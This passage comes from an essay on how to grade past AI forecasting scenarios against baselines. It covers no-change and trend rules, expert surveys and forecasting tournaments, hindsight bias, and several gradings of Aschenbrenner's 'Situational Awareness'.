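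Some critics doubt that a single parameter explains the error. They suspect that an estimate much earlier than 2050 would have seemed embarrassing in 2020, and that other assumptions would have shifted to prevent it. They also note that Cotra changed several parts of the model when she shortened her timelines in 2022, so the model must have allowed other answers. Alexander takes the suspicion seriously but finds it less convincing after looking at the details, because most of the other inputs were about right and the one bad input came from the only study available.

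The dispute matters for grading because biological anchors is an obvious candidate for a trend baseline for a 2021 scenario. It used trends, but Cotra also had to judge which biological comparison to believe and whether to adjust a measured rate. For a purely mechanical baseline, a grader would need to extend the published rates for spending, hardware and algorithms unchanged, and compare them only with claims about those quantities. That baseline would give no date for transformative AI, because no past trend in AI had used the human brain as a unit of measurement.

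## Surveys and forecasting tournaments of the time as baselines

The no-change and trend rules use almost none of what people knew about AI when a scenario was published. A baseline from surveys or forecasting tournaments of the time includes that knowledge, so it tests whether the scenario's author knew more than other informed people did. If most researchers already expected an event, including it in a scenario shows that the author was well informed, but not that the author had more foresight than others.

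To use a survey as a baseline, a grader has to turn its answers into forecasts on the scenario's claims. Surveys about AI usually ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening. If that year falls after the scenario's date, the grader records the baseline forecast as no. With further answers, such as the year by which respondents give the event a 10% chance, the grader can estimate a probability for the scenario's date. A panel that gives an event a 10% chance by 2024 and 50% by 2028 might give it about 30% by 2026, for a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens by then and 0.09 if it doesn't.

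### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers three times with largely the same questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 of them, about 21%, answered in May and June 2016. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Some gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and others gave the chance of success by certain years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averages put 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years.

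Scott Alexander graded the panel's answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the panel's median date and six that were late. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the panel's 90% range. A scenario writer who did better than the panel would have beaten a strong baseline.

The grade is less reliable than it looks, though. Alexander used 2023 as the panel's date for writing a high-school history essay and judged it exactly right. The averaged curve that Grace and colleagues published gave 2026, which would make the panel's forecast three years too late. Alexander says that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective, and he grades two tasks inconsistently. He counts transcribing accented speech and rebuilding a scene from a video as achieved when he grades the 2016 panel, but as still open when he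 grades the next one. Counting both as open throughout would cut the first panel's early arrivals from six to four.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, nearly all of them new. This time Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the respondents' median date and none had come on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range.

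This tally exaggerates the failure. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander checked in 2023. Three of the nine, including poker at World Series level, had happened before the survey, and respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. The other six were real misses. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey ended, when the panel had expected them to take 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. Because one product met all five, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

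The panel was even worse at predicting the order of events. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it did. Kokotajlo thinks the order of events is the part of his 2021 essay that he worked out by reasoning, so these experts would be a very weak baseline for it.

Many respondents may have been giving a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the median movement in the predicted dates was three years. The dates should have moved by six years if respondents were saying "about six years" each time, and not at all, apart from real news, if they had firm dates in mind.

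The third and much larger round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. Predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks carried over from 2022 and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. The predicted date at which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved much further, from 2060 to 2047.

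The wording of the question changed the forecasts about as much as a year of AI news did. Researchers who named a year put a 50% chance of automating every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. When the survey team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. A grader could therefore take several different baselines from the same survey. The team also asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so the answers are a poor match for claims that companies or the public will be using something by a certain date.

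The largest errors so far are in mathematics. The 2023 panel expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reports that by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that formal checkers verified. The 2016 panel's median date for journal-level theorems had been 2066. That panel got a good grade in 2023 because of its short-range forecasts, when it was still too early to tell whether its long-range ones were wrong.

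### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

The forecasts closest in time to "What 2026 looks like" came from a smaller project that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 through the prediction platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks over the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The benchmarks included MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exams in subjects from high-school to professional level.

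When the forecasts came out that August, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' median for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt thought was very bold. Steinhardt's own range might not have included 50%, and someone had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But a Google model reached 50.3% by the first deadline, in June 2022, when steady progress towards 52% in 2025 would have given about 18%.

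In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) reports telling a workshop that progress had been much faster than predicted. The MMLU result also fell outside the crowd's 90% range. Progress was slower on robustness, which for this project meant correctly classifying images altered to fool the model. Steinhardt found that combination worrying.

Hypermind's platform may have made the forecasters look more certain than they were. One of them explained, in a comment on Steinhardt's review *AI forecasting one year in*, that the platform limited how wide a range they could enter. This forecaster thought a wider range might have captured the MMLU result, but the MATH result of 50.3% would very likely still have been above the forecaster's 95th percentile.

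A trend rule would have had little data. Another reader recalled that the only MATH results available at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. Extrapolating from those results could not have accounted for this new way of using models.

Steinhardt then entered personal forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* compares them with forecasts from Hypermind and other groups at the second deadline, in June 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by then, while superforecasters, people who had predicted short-range questions unusually accurately in earlier tournaments, were still underestimating progress.

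Crowds did not always underestimate AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to those with better records. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias towards expecting too much or too little progress. They were only narrowly more accurate than chance, although some forecasters objected that many of the questions had closed more than a year before resolving, which is unusually early for Metaculus.

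Alexander cites a broader comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, covering 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The baseline was Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has occurred in $s$ of $n$ past trials a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ on the next one. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Its forecasters knew something about AI, but their advantage over the rule was about 30% smaller on those questions than on the full set.

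### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most useful test for grading scenarios is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, because it scored people and simple rules on the same questions. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to an account the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-range indicators. They worked first alone and then in groups. They could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting others' forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

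By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred. One of the four involved QuALITY, a benchmark that tests how well a model answers questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
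| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages rest on four questions. If we treat each as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' probabilities get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' get 0.58. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the surprising outcome happened in all four cases, so anyone who habitually gave high probabilities would score well, and we can't use these questions to measure false alarms.

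Forecasters did not always underestimate AI. On the Metaculus question *Question answering on long texts by 2025* (elifland, 2022), the crowd predicted that the best score on the harder part of QuALITY by January 2025 would be 80.6, but it was 69.7. The question drew only 36 forecasters and used a different measure from the tournament's, so it doesn't cancel the larger result.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

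Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extrapolated the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Why the simple rules did well

The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which duly failed to happen, or about quantities that changed slowly along an existing trend. A little algebra shows how much the first kind of question favours the no-change rule. Suppose an event has a true probability $p$. The no-change rule assigns it zero, so its expected Brier score is $p$. The best possible forecaster assigns it exactly $p$ and can expect $p(1-p)$. The highest skill score that this forecaster can reach against no change, taking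 the ratio of expected errors, is therefore

$$SS_{\max} = 1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = p$$

A forecaster who knows the exact odds earns an average skill score of only 0.01 on events with a 1% chance, but 0.70 on events with a 70% chance. Forecasting 5% for the 1% events does worse on average than the rule of always forecasting 0%, even though 5% is hardly alarmist. Tournaments about catastrophe contain many such unlikely events, and AI scenarios contain far fewer.

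The climate questions also favored the rule of predicting no change, because forecasters expected rapid progress that didn't happen. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

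The participants made the opposite mistake on AI, so the tournament's overall result probably doesn't apply to AI questions. The institute's summary reports the two rules' performance across all 38 questions, but not on AI separately. The four outcomes in the table suggest how the no-change rule would have done on AI. It gives the olympiad gold no chance and leaves every benchmark at its 2022 level. If it gets a Brier score of 1 on these four questions, the superforecasters have a skill score of about 0.18 against it and the experts about 0.42.

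A trend rule might well have beaten both groups on some benchmarks. When the tournament opened, scores on MATH had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in less than a year. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in 2023, so even this crude forecast would have implied a nearly solved benchmark by 2024. The olympiad had no comparable record to extend. The trend rule was therefore probably a stronger baseline than the experts where AI progress had already been measured, but it was of no use where it had not.

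Discussion did not reliably improve the forecasts. When participants forecast the cost of the largest AI training runs, experts began well above the superforecasters and then came down. Those who argued for low figures said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for a few years and that the current growth could not last. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the participants' forecasts implied spending growth of roughly 6% to 20% a year between 2024 and 2050, compared with the 34% to 91% that Epoch AI used in its own model.

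### What beating the experts shows

The informed public forecasts of 2021 and 2022 were a weak baseline for AI capabilities, and a scenario can beat them without containing much specific knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about AI in 2022 except that progress tends to be faster than researchers expect could have taken the AI Impacts panel's dates and halved every waiting time. On the five milestones that ChatGPT met, the panel's estimates were wrong by 6.4 years on average, and the halved ones by about 3.1. This forecaster would get a skill score of 0.52 without any idea of which tasks AI would be able to do first.

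I chose those milestones because they came early, which guarantees that halving helps. The same habit would have hurt accuracy on the climate questions. But a grader who uses experts as the baseline has the same problem, since nearly all the famous successes of AI scenarios are things that came sooner than experts thought. A writer who merely leans towards fast progress will get credit for them. It would be more impressive to predict which capabilities would come early and which would stay difficult.

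One can reply that these were the best public judgments available. Nobody was publishing clearly better forecasts in 2021, and the participants in the 2022 tournament easily outperformed the educated public. Leaning towards fast progress looks like an easy rule only in hindsight, because at the time it meant contradicting most credentialed people.

If a scenario was more accurate than the experts, a reader in 2021 would have done better to believe the scenario, however poor the experts' forecasts were. But beating the experts is much less convincing as evidence of lasting skill, because the scenario's advantage may come from an error the experts shared and could disappear once they correct it.

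The experts may also have been beatable because they spent little time on the questions. The 2016 survey took 12 minutes, and many respondents specialized in fields such as computer vision and may never have considered when AI would write a hit song. Tournament participants worked harder, but one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and losing motivation as the work piled up. In a discussion of the tournament, a commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. An author who spends weeks on one scenario should do better than people who give each question so little time. Doing so is an achievement that others can repeat, but it may reflect attention more than unusual foresight.

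Public surveys also leave out most of what specialists said to one another, including the views of the small group who followed language models closely in 2021. Someone in that group could seem to have much more foresight than the AI Impacts panel just by repeating what colleagues already thought.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

By 2026 forecasters had seen several years of these misses, and Cotra was better placed than most to correct for them. In January she published ten predictions in Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave it about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She scored the predictions on 13 August, with help from two AI models.

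| Area | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | A new strategy game at the level of a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A film of festival quality | Not done |
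| Making games | A simple visual novel | Probably done | A long game of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the July olympiad. The journal paper was harder to judge because AI agents had found the proofs, but people doubted the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while logistics and video were about on schedule.

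Her ten probabilities fit the results better than this suggests. About 61% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August. If each task had the same chance of being completed in any month, an 80% chance over the whole period means about 63% by that point, and a 20% chance means about 13%. She should therefore have expected between three and four of the ten to be completed by then, and the table shows three, or four with the journal paper. The constant monthly chance is a simplification, especially for an olympiad held once a year, but these ten tasks alone don't show that she was too cautious.

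The clearer miss was the METR time horizon, where by early March Cotra already considered her January forecast much too low.

She has erred in both directions. A year earlier she had taken part in a survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting that it would rise to an annual rate of about $17 billion when the reported figure was $30.5 billion. Part of the revenue error may come from a starting figure that was too low. Assuming that experts underestimate the pace of progress would have been a mistake on the 2025 benchmarks.

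Even Cotra, who was this well informed, relied on trends where she could. Her median forecast for Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, was 169 for the end of 2026. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was almost exactly the trend baseline. A grader who compares a scenario with both Cotra's forecast and the trend on such a quantity is effectively making one comparison.

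Cotra also mentions that several people whose views she respects told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. Their opinion would have been an easier contemporary baseline to beat than Cotra's own predictions.

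## Choosing the baseline fairly

In the METR example, changing the fitting window moved one forecast's skill score from 0.58 to −8. A grader who wants a particular result can usually find a baseline that produces it, and an honest grader can do the same without noticing. Four conditions make this harder.

The baseline should have the same information date as the scenario. If it uses later facts, the comparison is unfair to the author, who could not have known them. If it stops earlier, the author gets credit just for having newer information. Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasts fit Kokotajlo's essay almost perfectly because they date from the same month. The 2016 AI Impacts panel is five years too old for that essay, and the 2022 panel is a year too new. A mismatched panel can still be of some use, since it would be damning for the essay to lose to a panel with less information and impressive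 for it to beat one with more.

The baseline should also cover the same claims as the scenario, over the same period. It will look accurate if it skips the hard claims, or if it forecasts one year ahead when the scenario forecasts five.

Before looking at the outcomes, the grader should fix the baseline by writing down the metric, the fitting window, the survey question and the rule for turning survey answers into forecasts. A grader of an old scenario already knows roughly what happened, so a rule somebody else published earlier is safer than a new one.

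Finally, the baseline should be as strong as a competent person could have made it without special insight, because beating a weak one proves little. The line between competence and insight is unclear, but a workable test is whether somebody had published both the method and the data by the information date. For a 2021 scenario, Moore's law passes this test, but METR's time-horizon trend fails because METR did not publish the measure until 2025, even though its data points reach back to 2019. Thinking to measure time horizons in 2021 would have taken special insight, which a baseline should lack.

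### Claims that are hard to compare

Sometimes a survey used as the baseline has no answer to compare with a scenario's claim because nobody had asked the question. The grader could enter "no" for it, but that turns the baseline into a no-change rule on those claims, which is easy to beat. Suppose a scenario makes 40 claims and a survey covers 30 of them. The scenario gets 8 of the 30 wrong and the survey gets 12 wrong, for a skill score of 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. Of the other ten claims, eight come true. If the grader assumes the survey would have said no to all ten, the score rises to 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. If the grader assumes it would have been right on all ten, the score falls to 1 − 10/12, or 0.17. It seems best to report 0.33 with that range beside it. Raising a question nobody else has thought of is an achievement, but a missing survey answer doesn't show how hard the question was to answer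 correctly.

When a scenario predicts the right event but is years early or late, whether it beats the baseline can depend on how it is graded. Suppose a scenario puts an event four years away, a panel of experts puts it ten years away, and it happens after six. A yes-or-no grade at four years favors the panel, which correctly expected that the event wouldn't have happened yet. But the scenario missed by two years and the panel by four, so the scenario's skill score on timing is 0.5. A grader should report both results, because the first matters to someone who had to act by the fourth year, while someone judging the author's understanding cares more about the second. If the event still hasn't happened, the grader knows only that the scenario is off by at least the time since its predicted date.

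Some claims are conditional. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made many of these in "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay that predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, by 2027. In its China chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects extraordinary efforts from the Chinese Communist Party "if and when" it wakes up to AGI. If the party doesn't wake up to AGI, the claim is neither right nor wrong, and the grader should drop both the claim and the baseline's forecast. Aschenbrenner also predicts that China will be able to steal the key algorithms unless American labs tighten their security very soon. If the grader finds that the labs did not do so, the grader should score that claim.

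An unmet condition should excuse a failed prediction only if the author wrote that condition down. Every event in a year-by-year scenario depends on earlier ones, so an author who could cite unstated conditions would never be wrong.

Aschenbrenner's essay also extends a trend. It forecasts that the computation used to train leading models will keep growing at its existing rate of half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year. A trend baseline from the same data makes the same forecast, so the skill score is zero however large or small the error. A trend baseline can test such a scenario only where the scenario departs from the trend. Believing in a trend that other people expect to break may take good judgement, but only a contemporary baseline can measure that judgement.

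### Hindsight bias

A grader who tries to reconstruct what people expected in 2021 already knows what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much this matters in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read how the event had supposedly ended, but each group read a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

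Students who saw no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. In a second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know it, and the effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the effect was 8.7 points. A grader who reconstructs a contemporary baseline from memory has a very similar task.

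This kind of error is unfair to the scenario. Suppose informed people actually gave an event a 34% chance, the grader thinks they gave it 45%, and the scenario's author gave it 50%. If the event happens, the author's skill score should be 0.43, but the grader will calculate 0.17. For events that did not happen, the grader will tend to remember people as more doubtful than they were, which again makes the baseline look more accurate than it was.

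Hindsight can also make a vague passage in a scenario look precise. Fischhoff asked the students to rate the relevance of each sentence in the description on a seven-point scale. One sentence mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. A grader who knows about ChatGPT will probably find an old passage about chatbots more precise than it seemed at the time, and overlook the sentences that didn't match anything that happened later.

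The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. Graders of AI scenarios know the outcomes much better than these participants did and often care about the verdict, so their bias may be considerably larger or smaller than in these experiments.

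### Keeping the outcome out of the grade

Trying harder is not a good remedy for hindsight bias. *I knew it all along*, a later account of this research, describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff warned participants about the bias and told them to avoid it, but they still showed it. Considering other causal explanations for an outcome is more promising. *Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), reports that people who do this show less bias. A grader could write down, for each claim, how a well-informed person in 2021 might have argued for the opposite result.

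Dated documents help more because the grader doesn't have to rely on memory. In early 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. So if someone says in 2026 that everyone in 2021 saw a development coming, the grader should look for a survey or an article from 2021.

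It also helps to divide the work. One person can extract the claims and decide what would make each one true, without looking up any outcomes. Another can judge whether each event happened, without seeing the author's name or the surrounding text. The person who estimates how likely each claim looked at the time should ideally not know the outcome. That is hard for famous events, since almost anyone who can follow the AI research of 2021 has heard of ChatGPT, but it may be possible for claims about chip factories or export rules.

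A language model could in principle be the ignorant judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the easy method, telling a current model to forget everything after a certain date, does not work. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus. Some had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the rest had resolved after all the training data ended. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of their advantage on the older questions. The instruction removed 91% of it on business questions but only 33% on politics questions.

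The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, even though the two were about equally accurate on questions that were new to both. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because over 98% of it did not refer to later events.

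Other teams remove the knowledge by training models only on old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports a financial test in which access to later text raised the returns of one model's trading strategy from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent). One DatedGPT model was trained on data ending in 2020, shortly before Kokotajlo wrote his essay.

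Later documents are hard to keep out of old text, however. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931 and measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to it. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But the model also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its training text must have included some later documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 dated events and notes that a model's failure to recall later events is evidence against leaks only if the model can recall earlier ones.

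*What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) is the work closest to a grader's problem. It compares current models with GPT-2, retrained on records from before 2020, to test whether the current models' ratings depend on hindsight. It warns that the comparison can't isolate hindsight, because the models also differ in quality. A model trained on text up to mid-2021 would have the same weakness if it were used to judge AI scenarios. If it gave a claim a high probability, the claim was probably obvious, but a low probability would be much weaker evidence that the claim was hard to predict, because a competent person might still have seen the event coming.

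### Four gradings of "Situational Awareness"

Several people have graded Aschenbrenner's essay, and they differ more over what to grade than over the facts. Nathan Delisle audited its numbers in June 2025. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) covered a much wider range of claims in March 2026. Harris states that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the substantive analysis using the essay and web searches. Google's Gemini gave two rounds of criticism, according to Harris, who supplied the prompts and the framing. Claude was therefore judging, among other things, how much money AI companies like its own maker earn.

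| | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Computation, algorithms, investment, chips, power, revenue | Most of these, plus capabilities, government, security and China |
| Overall pace | Roughly as predicted | Investment and algorithms ahead, government response behind |
| AI revenue | Several months behind | Short of the prediction |
| China | Not graded | Mostly right, with two important misses |

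Delisle had to construct some of the claims. The essay gives the size of the largest training cluster as about 100,000 chips in 2024 and about one million in 2026. Delisle interpolated between them to get a 2025 target of about 300,000, then found that the largest confirmed clusters had 100,000 to 150,000. Another grader could have waited for 2026 and recorded no error for 2025.

Both graders started from Aschenbrenner's prediction that revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. Delisle checked an earlier milestone, $10 billion by early 2025, and counted it as met because Microsoft alone had reported a rate of $13 billion that January. Harris compared the $100 billion with a best figure of $60 billion and at first called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He softened the wording after a commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two didn't seem that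 bad, especially as it wasn't yet April.

The commenter had a good point. The essay has revenue doubling about every six months, so $100 billion at the start of July implies about $71 billion at the end of March, and $60 billion was only about six weeks behind. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rate alone passed $65 billion at the end of July, up from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. The prediction would still be wrong if one company had to reach $100 billion, but the whole industry's combined revenue would come much closer.

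The graders of Aschenbrenner's claims about a race with China did not agree on the question. Delisle left the race out, and Harris's first version gave it little space. A commenter called it the essay's biggest crux and saw no arms race, believing that Chinese labs only copied other companies' models. Harris then added a section on China that credits Aschenbrenner with getting most specifics right, including 7-nanometre chips, power infrastructure and espionage, but faults him for not foreseeing that China would innovate independently and that open models would thrive. Another commenter thought Chinese companies had become more competitive but saw little sign of a large state effort. Replying to the first commenter, Claude conceded that the answer depends on how one defines an arms race.

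Scenarios sometimes get too much credit for specific details. Aschenbrenner's chapter already describes China's 7-nanometre chips and its decade of building power plants as facts of 2024. A no-change baseline would also get the chips right, and a trend baseline would get the power plants right. The chapter's forecast was that China had a very reasonable chance of making such chips on a large scale within a few years.

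Two further gradings appeared within weeks of each other. *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On* (Dubach, 2026) found eight predictions about technology and infrastructure confirmed and eight about political economy falsified, a hit rate of 50%. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), a forum post written with AI assistance, found three predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. If "on track" counts as true, the hit rate on the settled claims is 75%. Edison also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it much harder to skew later regrading.

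Forecasts written to be graded avoid most disputes about which claims to extract, but not about how to score them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own year-ahead predictions, reports 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if they count as half a hit.

### When the baseline decides the result

A sceptic could object that if the choice of baseline can decide the result, a skill score only puts a number on the grader's opinion of what was obvious. Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast shows how serious this objection is. His essay starts from revenue of about $2 billion in February 2024. Suppose the grader requires a single company to reach the target, takes Anthropic's $65 billion as the outcome for July 2026, and measures each miss in doublings.

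| Forecast for July 2026 | Revenue rate | Miss in doublings | Aschenbrenner's skill score against it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Situational Awareness" | $100 billion | 0.62 | |
| No change | $2 billion | 5.02 | 0.88 |
| Doubling every six months | $57 billion | 0.19 | −2.3 |

The forecast looks excellent against one baseline and poor against the other. The usual reply to the objection is to report several baselines side by side, and here the two scores together are more informative than either alone. Aschenbrenner was right that revenue would grow enormously, but so was anyone who extended the trend, and the essay's figure was less accurate because it went above the trend. (A grader who prefers the industry's total revenue would need an industry total for February 2024 as well, or the trend baseline would start too low.)

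Reporting several baselines lets both admirers and critics of a scenario pick the results that suit them. Requiring the scenario to beat every baseline makes sense when the baselines are variants of one rule, such as the same trend fitted over different windows, but is too strict when they are very different forecasts. If a scenario and three baselines are equally good and their errors are independent, the scenario will come first only one time in four.

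A grader can limit both problems by naming a few baselines in advance and saying what each is for. The contemporary baseline helps readers decide whether to trust a scenario over a survey of experts, while the trend baseline shows whether the scenario's author added anything to the published data. Because the two serve different purposes, the grader has no reason to average them when they give different results.

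## Giving credit for correct calls that were not obvious

A skill score based on yes-or-no grades shows whether a scenario made fewer errors than its baseline, but it counts every error equally. Beating the baseline on a routine product launch earns as much credit as beating it on a discovery almost nobody expected. One remedy is a difficulty weight, a multiplier that gives a correct claim more credit the less expected it was. There are several ways to set this weight, and some encourage authors to gamble.

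### What equal credit rewards

Safe claims raise a hit rate, as the quiet occasions did for Finley. The economist Bryan Caplan had at one point won all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. He offered odds of 100 to 1 in one of them, but that win counts as much toward his hit rate as a win at even odds.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the report's 69 past predictions with their verdicts. Of these, 33 were full hits, a rate of 48%, but the predictions mix safe calls with long shots. In 2019 the report predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. In 2023 it predicted little progress on global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments, and in 2024 that Nvidia's challengers would make no real dent in its position.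 It also predicted in 2024 that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist, which happened. Each of these four predictions counts as one hit, although a no-change baseline would have got the first three right.

The State of AI Report says that most of its calls are for events with low base rates, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Someone who denied all 69 of its predictions would have been right 36 times, or 52%, if partial hits count as failures. That is slightly better than the report did, but readers would not have learned from the denials which developments to expect.

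Whether 33 hits, a hit rate of 48%, is a good result depends on how likely the events looked beforehand. If a well-informed reader would have given each one a 30% chance, we should expect about 21 hits, and 33 is impressive. At 60% each, we should expect about 41, and 33 is poor.

The same problem affects comparisons within the record. For predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the report scored 75% on industry and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The report concludes that it is better at predicting what AI companies will do than what governments and dealmakers will. That may be true, but the industry calls may also have been easier. Lenient grading can also make the scores misleading. In 2021 the report predicted that a new image-recognition model would match the best existing accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. It counted this as a hit, although the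 model it cited was 1.35 percentage points less accurate and had about a fifth of the parameters.

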